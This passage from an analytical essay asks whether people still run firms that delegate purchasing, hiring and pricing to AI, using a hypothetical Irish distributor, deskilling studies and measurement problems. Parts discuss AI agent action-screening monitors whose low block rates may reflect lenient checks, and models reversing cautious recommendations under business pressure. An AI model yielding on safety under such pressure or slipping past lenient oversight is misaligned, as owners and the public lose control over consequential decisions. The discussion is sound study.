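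A criterion that requires people to approve individual decisions would wrongly imply that the trading fund's staff don't control it. The staff chose the rules, understand them and can change them at any time. Their control weakens if markets start behaving in ways the rules weren't designed for, or if the fund replaces its rules with a model trained on past prices whose trades the staff can't explain. Kozlovski notes that the tracing condition is deliberately vague about whether people must understand how such a system works internally or only how it typically behaves. If knowing its typical behaviour is enough, the staff could still meet the condition by testing the model and limiting its daily losses.

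The manager who changes only trivial things shows why the size of decisions matters. Suppose a batch contains 190 routine orders of 500 euros and ten season-long contracts of 50,000 euros, and she changes 20 of the routine orders. She has intervened in 10% of the batch by number but less than 2% by value. Her override rate looks healthy, but the contracts that commit the firm for months go through unread. By most people's standards, a chief executive who ignored the small orders and negotiated the contracts would be running the purchasing department.

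### Firms that already ran on routines

A critic could say that these criteria hold AI to a standard large companies have never met. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent in its own right and hold views most of its members reject. Suppose the distributor's three directors agree to open a second warehouse only if there is enough demand and the loan is affordable.

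| Director | Enough demand? | Affordable loan? | Open the warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoife | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brendan | Yes | No | No |
| Ciara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think demand is sufficient and two think the loan is affordable, but two oppose the warehouse. If the board wants its decisions to follow from its stated reasons, it has to open a warehouse that most of its members think is a mistake. The political theorist David Runciman went further in *The Handover* (2023), arguing that people gave up much of their control long ago to states and corporations, which are also artificial agents. If so, a firm run by an AI system would be a new form of an existing arrangement.

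The warehouse decision is a weaker precedent than it looks because, although it goes against what most directors want, it still depends on what they think. If Aoife or Brendan became more pessimistic about demand, the majority on that question would change and the warehouse would not open. At stage 3, by contrast, a change in the purchasing manager's views would not affect 194 orders, because she doesn't know what they are.

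Routines are the more serious objection, since in many of them nobody decides anything. Before it bought the AI system, the distributor may have ordered the same number of inner tubes every March because it had done so the year before, and raised its prices by 3% each January for reasons nobody remembered. If the criterion required fresh judgement for every decision, the distributor would have failed it even then, as would probably every sizeable firm. The fair comparison is therefore between a firm with AI and the same firm before it adopted AI, one type of decision at a time.

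A comparison with the old routine can favour the AI system. If the March order was pure habit, a system that changes the order when the managers' plans change gives them more control over it than they had before. But people in the old routine could also notice mistakes. The warehouse foreman saw the unsold boxes, and a clerk typing the order could ask whether the number was right. They may seldom have spoken up, and in some firms, like the insurer whose doctors signed refusals in batches, the people in the routine seem to have added nothing. The result for a particular firm therefore depends partly on how often someone noticed a problem and got it changed. Old emails and cancelled orders might show this, if the firm checks them before everyone who remembers the old routine has left.

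### Doing a task and governing

Another possible dividing line came from the argument among AI executives in November 2026. According to Castro, Dario Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He objected to the first on principle but was willing to accept much of the second. He would still slow or stop some of it, for instance where it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough supervision.

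Amodei was talking about society when he distinguished tasks from governing, and a firm isn't a democracy. The distinction also suits his company commercially, because the company sells the software that does the tasks. But the distinction is still useful inside a firm. If the managers have decided how much stock to hold and which factories are acceptable, placing the orders is a task. If the AI system decides what the distributor should sell, whose job to cut or how to weigh the staff's weekends against the customers' convenience, it is much closer to governing, because it sets the terms on which other people live and work.

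Small decisions are hard to classify as either carrying out a task or governing the firm. Rejecting one applicant could be the last step of a task that a manager specified, but a system that makes all the rejections decides who may work at the company. The managers made most of that decision themselves if they gave the system detailed job requirements and a rule for close calls, but the system made it if they asked only for "good people". The more an instruction leaves open, the more carrying it out becomes a form of governing, even if it is still called a task.

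Amodei also allowed for people keeping some work that AI does better. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply, he said people may want to take part so that they continue to understand and control things that matter to them. At the distributor, for example, a buyer could negotiate with two or three factories each year even though the software would get a slightly better price.

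### One threshold or a profile

A workable criterion for any one type of decision can combine parts of the other criteria. People control that type of decision if its results would change when the reasons of the people in charge changed, if somebody at the firm knows enough to notice when the results fail to change, and if that person can correct the problem at a cost the firm can bear. This doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions, so the trading fund meets the criterion. Approving two hundred decisions without reading them doesn't add control, so the approval button in stage 3 doesn't count towards meeting it.

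Applying the criterion to the distributor gives a profile. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar map for laboratories, showing who does each activity and who has authority over each consequential decision about it.

| Type of decision | Before the AI system | Stage 3 | Stage 4, with detailed instructions and regular inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities to reorder | Partly, since staff corrected habits | Barely | Partly, through stock rules |
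| Choice of factories | Yes | Barely | Yes, through limits on what the system may change |
| Discounts for repair shops | Yes, case by case | Barely | Partly |
| Hiring | Yes | Only among shortlisted applicants | No, unless a rejected applicant asks for a person |
| Yearly budget | Yes | Partly, by veto | Partly, since the directors set the total |
| Opening a warehouse or selling the firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

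Liu and Xu would sort such decisions by risk. AI could make low-risk decisions alone, propose medium-risk ones under human supervision, and only assist with high-risk ones. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but the secretary who turned away students made only low-risk decisions, so a firm that sorts by risk also has to inspect its low-risk decisions as a group.

Sometimes people need a single answer to whether a firm is run by people, for example because a law applies only to human-run firms or a buyer wants to know what kind of company it is. Averaging over all the firm's decisions would be a poor way to get one. The distributor makes far more decisions about orders and prices than its board makes, so if every decision counted equally, the firm would count as run by software as soon as software took over the small ones. If decisions were weighted by the money at stake, the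 firm could count as human-run for as long as the directors still made the decisions about the warehouse and the sale of the company. Hiring would hardly affect either average, since the distributor may take on only ten people a year.

A better threshold lists in advance the types of decision that matter and requires people to control all of them. Strong control of budgeting could then not make up for weak control of hiring. The list would still depend on who drew it up. A family that cares mainly about its dividends might list the budget and the sale of the firm, and conclude that people run the distributor at every stage. A family that cares who works there and whom it buys from would conclude that people no longer run it at stage 3.

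## Whether managers could take the decisions back

Defenders of delegation could accept all of this about the distributor and still say that people run it. At stage 4 the managers approve nothing in advance, but they could cancel the software tomorrow and order the inner tubes themselves. On this view, people still run a firm as long as they could take back control of it.

Whether managers could take the decisions back may be a question of legal right, practical ability or willingness to pay. Managers keep the legal right through all four stages. To have the ability, they need people who know the factories and customers, and records those people can use. Managers with both the right and the ability may still leave the decisions with the AI, because taking them back would cost more than it gained.

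### The price of going back

Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement "contingent delegation". The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can step in afterwards, but only at a high cost. In their simple version, the agent's choice may cause the principal a small or a large loss, and the cost of reversing it lies between the two. She therefore overrules the agent only when the loss is large, and lets a small loss stand even when she knows about it. One of their examples is a president whose powers can be taken away only by impeachment.

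Suppose one member of the family holds most of the distributor's shares. She estimates that the AI system's purchasing choices cost her 100,000 euros a year, after subtracting the wages of the people who would do the work instead. Some of that is lost profit, and some is the value she puts on old suppliers that the system has dropped. She expects the loss to continue for five years.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 4 |
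|---|---|---|
| Who could take over | Buyers who still study each order | Nobody at the firm |
| Loss over five years if she does nothing | 500,000 euros | 500,000 euros |
| One-off cost of taking the decisions back | 50,000 euros | 600,000 euros |
| Result of taking them back | +450,000 euros | −100,000 euros |
| Largest yearly loss she would tolerate | 10,000 euros | 120,000 euros |

The manager would take the decisions back at stage 2. At stage 4 she would leave them with the AI system, because taking them back would mean recruiting a buying team and paying for the team's mistakes while it learned. Her legal rights are the same at both stages.

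The last row of the table measures how far the system can depart from her wishes before she acts. At stage 4 that is 120,000 euros a year, less than 4% of the distributor's profit. The defenders are partly right, because she still controls anything that would cost her more, provided she notices it. But she might never notice a loss of 100,000 euros, which is about an eighth of one percent of the firm's sales.

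Her answer also depends on how far ahead she looks and how many of the decisions she tries to take back. Over seven years the loss would be 700,000 euros, and rebuilding the team would be worth the cost. She might also take back only the choice of factories. If that cost 150,000 euros and saved 40,000 a year, she would be 50,000 better off after five years.

One objection is that managers who decline to take decisions back because it would cost too much are still making a decision. A shop with nine years left on its lease can't easily move, but nobody thinks the landlord runs it. However, the landlord doesn't choose the stock, and the shopkeeper knew the length of the lease before signing. The distributor's owner may never have noticed the cost of reversal rise from 50,000 to 600,000 euros, because the buyers left one at a time and each departure appeared in the accounts as a saved salary.

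### Whether the skill survives

Much of the stage 4 cost depends on how quickly people lose a skill they no longer use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The software ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without it in the three months before its introduction with examinations without it in the three months after.

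Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the decline. However, on days when the software was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before the centres introduced it. The doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, but a change in the patients could also produce this pattern.

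A Norwegian trial is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, differences small enough to be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the software didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegians even while it was running, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study.

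Doctors in both countries kept doing the examinations themselves, so they resemble the distributor's managers in the early stages more than at stage 4. Neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work altogether.

The evidence from software is mostly about learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn something new, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and the lowest scores came from developers who had delegated the work to the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later scores without it, mainly for people who had asked it to explain things. These trials bear more on a buyer who joined the distributor at stage 3 than on its veteran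 buyer, because the newer buyer has never drawn up an order alone and has no old skill to recover.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw skills declining, and more than 60% expected a real threat within three to five years. These answers are impressions, and executives who have read about the Polish doctors may be quicker to see the same decline in their own staff.

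### Companies that brought people back

Some firms have reversed course. Ford said in June 2026 that it had relied too heavily on AI for quality control and had spent three years hiring 350 veteran engineers to fix the resulting problems (Quartz, 2026). It recruited them from among former employees and suppliers, and their work included training younger engineers and reprogramming the AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Ford then topped J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years (The Next Web, 2026, *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers*). The ranking can't show how much of the improvement came from these engineers, since a carmaker changes many other things in three years.

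Ford had advantages that the distributor lacks. Customers complain about faulty cars, so Ford could tell that something was wrong. Experienced engineers were still available, and many already knew the company. Ford could also afford them. If each cost 150,000 dollars a year, the whole group would cost about 52 million, a small sum for a large carmaker. Ford also kept its AI systems and put people back in a position to correct them.

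Surveys suggest that employers often regret replacing staff with AI. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, and that Forrester expected companies to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower pay. *The AI boomerang effect* (TechSpot, 2026) cites some studies in which roughly a third of firms had rehired some staff or regretted replacing them. These figures are about jobs, and a firm can rehire people without giving them back any decisions. For example, a buyer hired offshore at lower pay might spend all day approving the AI system's orders.

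Returning workers may also cost more than employers hope. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) cites a survey by the assessment company SHL of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Of those whose employers had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and another 42% wanted assurances about their future security. For the distributor, the 600,000 euros includes a higher wage for a returning buyer.

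Published reversals are weak evidence of how many firms could reverse. At stage 4, the distributor's owner dislikes what the AI system does but keeps it because going back costs too much, so her firm looks like a satisfied customer from outside.

### The claim of irreversible entanglement

Unlike the defenders of delegation, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict an "irreversible entanglement" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Markets and essential infrastructure would come to depend so heavily on AI that removing it would risk collapse, and people would lose the skills they would need to take charge again. The three writers compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

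Lambiotte's *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) shows how part of this could happen. In his model, people work either alone or with AI, tend to copy whoever is doing better, and lose skill while they rely on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI's work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to working alone only if the value of AI's work falls below about 0.32, at the model's standard settings. Between those two values, the established habit persists. A period of low AI prices can therefore leave people dependent on AI after prices rise again.

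In the model, the point at which people go back to working without AI depends on how fast they relearn a skill, not on how fast they lose it. If they relearn twice as fast, they go back once AI's value falls below 0.49. Two populations with the same average skill can end up in opposite states, and a return is more likely if the skill belongs to people who still work without AI. The distributor might therefore do better with one expert buyer who never uses the system than with five colleagues who each half remember the job. However, the people in Lambiotte's model copy one another without planning ahead, whereas a firm can foresee the problem and prepare for it.

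The power grid complicates the claim because it shows that people can depend on a system and still control what it does. Nobody can do without electricity, but engineers can redirect power and governments can set rules for the grid. Similarly, the distributor's owner may not need a buying team if she can rewrite the AI system's instructions so that it returns to her old suppliers. That would cost far less than 600,000 euros, but somebody at the firm must still know which suppliers were worth keeping and be able to tell whether the new instructions worked.

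The first of three common replies to the claim is that firms can rehire, as Ford did. But Ford could draw on people who had learned their work before AI did it, and there may be fewer of them in future. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data showing that by September 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak. It warns that if companies stop hiring juniors now, they will have no senior developers in five to ten years. How easily the distributor could reverse its decision similarly depends on its rivals. If the Cork firm has also dismissed its buyers, there may still be plenty of them looking for work next year, but hardly any in ten years.

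Firms can also switch AI suppliers. If another system chose better factories, the owner could recover most of her 100,000 euros a year without hiring anybody. Switching is a good remedy for a bad system, but it doesn't return any decisions to the managers, and the firm needs its own order history and product records in a form that another system can read.

The remaining reply is that firms can keep people in practice. Singh and colleagues list ways that institutions do this, such as having staff handle some cases without AI or commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. They report that the energy company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

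A firm has to weigh the cost of keeping its staff in practice against other uses of the money. Suppose that for 30,000 euros a year the distributor could keep two buyers placing some orders by hand, and that this would cut the stage 4 cost of reversal from 600,000 to 200,000. After five years it would have spent 150,000. If the owner then faced her loss of 100,000 a year for the next five years, she would take the decisions back and save 300,000 after paying for the reversal. The practice pays for itself only if the chance of such a loss is above one in two. An owner who thought it was one in five would be right, on these figures, to let the buyers go.

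Singh and colleagues' model leads to a similar conclusion. Keeping workers engaged lowers output now and helps later, mainly when the AI fails, so this reason to do it weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. The distributor's owner has a different problem, because her system runs without breaking down but buys from the wrong factories. A firm that keeps just enough skill to get through an outage may have too little to disagree with a system that is running normally.

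### Testing a power nobody uses

A family that has never taken a decision back from its AI system cannot know whether it could. Good results with the system running are poor evidence that it could manage alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Predictions based on how well they did with AI overestimated how well they would do alone.

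A firm could test whether its managers can take the decisions back by temporarily turning the system off. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a similar study, in which four days without language models exposed gaps in how office workers did their jobs. The distributor could go further and have its staff run one product line for a month using factory quotations and the warehouse foreman's counts, then compare costs, shortages and hours worked with the system's results.

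A drill would also show how many decisions people could take back. Two buyers who spent ten minutes on each decision could make about 450 a week between them. The distributor makes 100,000 decisions a year, or about 2,000 a week, so the buyers could cover less than a quarter of them, and the managers would have to choose which mattered most.

Whether to warn the staff before a drill depends on what the firm wants to learn. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. Those who lost it did worse on these problems and were less persistent than people who had never had it. They had used AI for only twelve problems, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten arithmetic, and the sudden change may have discouraged them.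 A surprise drill at the distributor would include this effect, as a real outage would. A drill announced a month ahead would show what the staff could do with time to prepare, which is closer to what would happen if the owner decided to take purchasing back.

Short drills also make the firm look better prepared than it is, because the shelves are still full of stock that the AI system ordered, and a buyer's bad choice in March may not show until the summer. Letting a buyer manage one product line for a whole season would be a fairer test, and would keep that buyer in practice. The firm should also request a full copy of its own data from the supplier and check that somebody can use it.

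A drill can't show that the owner would be willing to pay to take purchasing back. She could make her willingness more credible by deciding in advance what yearly loss would lead her to do it, and by setting aside the money. At stage 4 she would have to set aside 600,000 euros, nearly a fifth of a year's profit, while the rival in Cork could spend the same amount on lower prices.

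## What a count of human-owned firms leaves out

The Irish companies register would list both the distributor and its rival in Cork as firms with human owners and directors, even if the distributor had kept its buyers and the rival had dismissed all of its own. Someone who measured how far AI had taken over the trade by counting human-owned firms would conclude that nothing had happened. Researchers met a similar problem around 1930, when many American companies had so many shareholders that a list of them no longer showed who ran the business.

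### What shareholder lists did not reveal

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, studied who could in practice choose the boards of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished five types of control, and Berle and Means (1932), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, gave the figures.

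| Type of control | Who chooses the board | Share of companies | Share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | A person or small group with nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | A person or group with more than half | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | Someone who controls the votes without owning most of the company | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A holder with less than half, but enough to win votes in practice | 23% | 14% |
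| Management control | The managers, because no shareholder is large enough to oppose them | 44% | 58% |

Receivers, who take charge of insolvent companies, ran the remaining 1%. The most common legal device was a chain of companies. Suppose someone owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third. That person controls the third company with about an eighth of the money its shareholders have put in.

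Shareholders owned the companies in every row, but in the last one they mostly signed the voting forms that the managers sent them, in effect approving the managers' choices. Managers controlled 44% of the companies but 58% of the wealth, because the biggest companies tended to have the most scattered shareholders.

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the companies. They had presumed it for the rest of the 44% because they could not find a large shareholder, but a family might have been holding its shares under several names. In *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank review this and later disputes. They accept that American companies vary more than Berle and Means suggested, but still consider the separation of ownership and control a fair starting point.

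Zeitlin's objection also applies to AI. A researcher who finds no record of a manager overruling the software can't conclude that the software is in charge, because the manager may have written the software's instructions.

### An industry that looks nine-tenths human

Suppose a wholesale industry has a hundred firms with total sales of 1,000 million euros a year. Ninety are established firms still owned and managed by people, and they sell 800 million. The other ten are newcomers that an AI system has run from the start, and they sell 200 million. People own the newcomers too, since software cannot hold shares, so a count based only on ownership would find no shift. Counting the newcomers as AI-run puts the shift at 10%.

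The ninety established firms have gone different distances through the distributor's four stages. In thirty of them, with sales of 500 million, AI determines 80% of the activity, meaning that people approve the decisions behind it without controlling them or never see them. In another forty, with sales of 250 million, the figure is 30%. The last twenty sell 50 million and leave nothing to AI. Weighting each firm by its sales gives

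AI-determined share = sum of (sales × share of activity AI determines) / total sales.

| Group | Firms | Sales (million euros) | AI-determined, broad criterion | AI-determined, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy delegators | 30 | 500 | 80%, or 400 | 20%, or 100 |
| Partial delegators | 40 | 250 | 30%, or 75 | 0 |
| No delegation | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-run newcomers | 10 | 200 | 100%, or 200 | 100%, or 200 |
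| Whole industry | 100 | 1,000 | 675 (67.5%) | 300 (30%) |

By the broad criterion, AI determines 67.5% of the industry's activity, or 675 million euros, although only 10% of the firms are AI-run. Of that amount, 475 million euros (70%) is in firms that survived with the same owners and, in many cases, the same managers. Newspapers would write about the ten newcomers and miss most of the change, because the surviving firms had nothing to announce.

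The broad criterion treats a decision as AI-determined if no person at the firm studied it, which would include the trades of a fund whose own staff wrote the trading rules. The stricter criterion counts only decisions whose errors nobody at the firm could have noticed and corrected at a bearable cost, in line with the earlier criteria for human control. If 20% of the activity at the heavy delegators meets the stricter criterion, and none at the other established firms does, the AI-determined share falls to 30%, and only a third of that share is in surviving firms.

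Two researchers with identical data could therefore report that AI had taken over two-thirds of the industry or less than a third. The 37.5-point gap is nearly twice the newcomers' entire share of sales. Anyone who publishes such a figure has to say which criterion produced it, and should ideally publish both figures.

The 100% figure for the newcomers is also an assumption. Businesses announced as AI-run have so far kept people in charge of several important decisions. If people controlled half of what the newcomers did, the two estimates would fall to 57.5% and 20%.

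A threshold can improve a count of firms. For example, a firm could count as AI-run if AI determines more than half of its activity. Forty firms with 70% of the sales then qualify. That is close to the 67.5% of activity that AI determines, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The threshold adds the 100 million euros of activity that people still control at the heavy delegators and leaves out the 75 million that AI determines at the partial ones. If every firm in an industry had handed over 45% of its activity, none would qualify.

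### Why customers do not notice

A repair shop in Galway that buys inner tubes compares prices, delivery times and how often the tubes split, but it rarely knows whether a person or a program chose the factory. Economists call a quality that buyers cannot check, even after using the product, a credence quality. Organic farming is the usual example, because an organic apple may look and taste like any other. Whether people made a firm's decisions is also a credence quality, so customers can reward a firm for delegating decisions to AI without knowing that it did.

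Starting from the 67.5% in the example, any of these changes would raise the AI-determined share next year:

| Change | Rise in the AI-determined share |
|---|---|
| The heavy delegators go from 80% to 90% to match a competitor's prices | 5 points |
| Customers move 30 million euros of orders from firms without AI to the heavy delegators | 2.4 points |
| Customers move 20 million euros of orders from the partial delegators to the newcomers | 1.4 points |

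All of this can happen without any firm closing or changing owners, and the number of AI-run firms stays at ten. In the second case, no firm even changes how it works. A manager who still studied every order would see only that sales were down.

Some shopkeepers might prefer to live among firms that people run. But one shop's orders hardly affect how many such firms survive, while paying more for inner tubes raises the shop's own costs, so each shopkeeper has a reason to buy from the cheapest supplier and hope that others do not. Managers who check less because their rivals do are in much the same position. Organic farmers partly solved a similar problem with labels and inspections. A label for firms run by people would need a criterion that an inspector could check. If it only required a person to approve every order, the distributor would qualify at stage 3. An inspector would learn more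 by planting bad orders and counting how many the managers stopped.

Customers may also have no reason to care. They never controlled the distributor, and they benefit from cheaper inner tubes. But their choices are not evidence that anyone wanted the industry to be run this way.

### What surveys of firms measure

The best-known official measure of AI adoption, the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, counts firms that use AI at all. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses saying they used AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

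The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October because of an executive order, as Willison noticed. It now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. Some owners may still take the term to mean something more advanced than the chatbot that writes their invoices, so the reported rate could fall even if no firm changes what it does.

Weighting changes this measure as much as it changed Berle and Means's. A Census study found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

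The survey both overstates and understates how much control firms have handed to AI. It counts a firm as a user if one employee asked a chatbot to improve an advertisement, and it counts a firm that has handed over purchasing, pricing and hiring the same way. It may also miss some firms, if their managers do not realise that the ordering software they bought from a supplier contains AI.

The Culled Criterion adds that 66% of the firms using AI said it mainly augmented tasks that people do. But the distributor's purchasing manager might give the same answer at stage 3, since she still approves every batch and the software helps her get through it. Employment figures don't show who makes the decisions either, because a manager can keep her job after she stops making the ones that used to come with it. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had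 not changed their total number of employees in the previous six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

The Bureau could better measure whether people run a firm by asking what share of its purchases, by value, went ahead last month without a person studying them. Many owners would have to guess, but those whose software logs which items a manager opens could look it up.

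### What usage data measure

AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, which surveys can't measure. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into augmentation, where the person works through the task with the AI, and automation, where the person hands the task over. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports that on the Claude.ai website in January 2025, 55% of conversations were augmentation and 41% were automation. Automation led in August, 49% to 47%, but by November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%.

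This apparently stable balance comes from conversations on the website, which represent consumers rather than firms. Businesses mostly use Anthropic's API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, as Anthropic explains. Automated use dominates in the API data, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report.

Tasks may also change in size while the share delegated stays the same. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Anthropic used the pay for similar freelance jobs to estimate that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. If the distributor's managers delegated half of their requests in both years, but the requests grew from drafting an email to planning a season's stock, the percentage would not change.

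Classifications also differ. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports research by three independent groups, including one at Stanford and one at Oxford, on about 250,000 conversations with Claude and its programming agent. They found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. Earlier work had encouraged the belief that people kept such tasks for themselves.

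Usage data overstate the loss of control when people review the AI's work after the conversation ends, because the AI company can't see that review. A manager who asks for a complete buying plan and then spends two days rewriting it would appear to have delegated the plan. The data understate the loss when someone discusses a task with the AI at length and then does whatever it suggested, because the record would show a person working through the task. At stage 4 there may be hardly any conversation to classify, since the distributor's agent places orders on a standing instruction a manager typed two years ago.

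### What "leading" the work means

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 is the most direct published attempt to measure who does a company's work. The scale comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic's own models did the rating. According to the same report, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work that month and was fully autonomous in none of it.

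AI's share of the same company's research was zero, a quarter or nearly all, depending on the criterion. In the invented industry, the answers differed because the criteria were made up for that purpose, but here the differences come from the company's own records.

A share of 26% could overstate the loss of human control. Someone has to choose which problems the company works on, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes that choice as the job of its most senior people. If they keep that job, Claude could lead most of the work while people set the company's direction. Claude's large share of Anthropic's new code shows even less about control, because a person may have specified exactly what the code should do.

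The 26% could also understate the loss. Work that a person nominally leads may depend on plans and summaries that an AI system wrote and people approved without much study. Anthropic says its systems screen every action its agents take before it happens. It says they made more than a billion such decisions in August and blocked about one action in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 that month. As with a manager's override rate, a low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the check is lenient.

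Anthropic also has a reason to report a higher figure, which impresses investors, and a reason to report a lower one, which reassures regulators. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has already published an outside evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had unusual access to the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,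 though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of that speedup to AI, mainly to the help AI gave researchers.

A speedup and a share of the work measure different things. Researchers might work twice as fast with a good assistant while still making every decision themselves, and a company might let AI lead half of its projects without getting any faster. METR's figures support the view that AI matters a great deal to how fast Anthropic develops its models, but they don't show how many of the decisions people still control.

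### How much of the control goes to suppliers

In the companies that Berle and Means studied, managers gained the control that shareholders lost. It is less clear who gains when managers lose control to software. The AI system determines the orders, but calling this a gain for the system assumes it wants something. Control can also lapse without passing to anyone, as the tax cases suggested. It is easier to ask whose choices the orders reflect, which may be those of the company that built the system.

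*Behavioural feasible set*, by the economist Taejin Park, describes three levels of control over an AI system. The supplier sets limits while training the model, the firm writes instructions, and the employee asks the questions. The firm can change the second and third levels but not the first. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the firm delegates its judgement to a system whose limits the supplier has set.

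The paper measures how firmly a system prefers one of two options by p, the chance that it recommends that option when nobody pushes it either way. It then works out how far the system would have to depart from its usual behaviour before it stopped preferring that option. Using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the minimum is

distance needed = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

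A firm's instructions must shift the system's behaviour by a distance of 0.51 to change its usual recommendation if it makes that recommendation 90% of the time, and by 1.61 if it does so 99% of the time. If the supplier's training allows a distance of only 1, the firm can change the first system's usual recommendation, but not the second's, however it words its instructions.

Park tested this on twenty invented business decisions. In one, tests of a food product show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring the level or stop and find the source. Each model answered fifty times without pressure, and fifty times each under pressure from shareholders, from competitors, and from a financial crisis. *Behavioural feasible set* counts a reversal when the model switched from mostly recommending the cautious option to mostly recommending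 the other.

| Model | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before the supplier's final training | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| Llama, after it | 5 of 57 | 9% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 1 of 60 | 2% |

The denominators differ because Park counted only decisions where the model initially favoured the cautious option. Neither GPT nor Claude ever reversed on physical safety or honesty.

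The comparison between two versions of Llama, an openly available model from Meta, is the clearest evidence that the final training causes the rigidity, since the underlying model is the same. But it somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the earlier version only barely preferred the cautious options (58% on average), so almost any pressure could reverse its preference. All four models were small, the newest from 2025, and the pressure was only a little added context, such as an imminent bankruptcy. A firm's standing instructions can be much more specific. The results show that suppliers' limits exist and differ between suppliers, but they are a poor guide to how far a current system would follow the distributor's written policy.

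The limits may also be good. Suppose the distributor discovers that some brake pads might be faulty, and the family wants to wait for more complaints before recalling them. A system that always recommended a recall would take a little control from the family, and cyclists would be safer.

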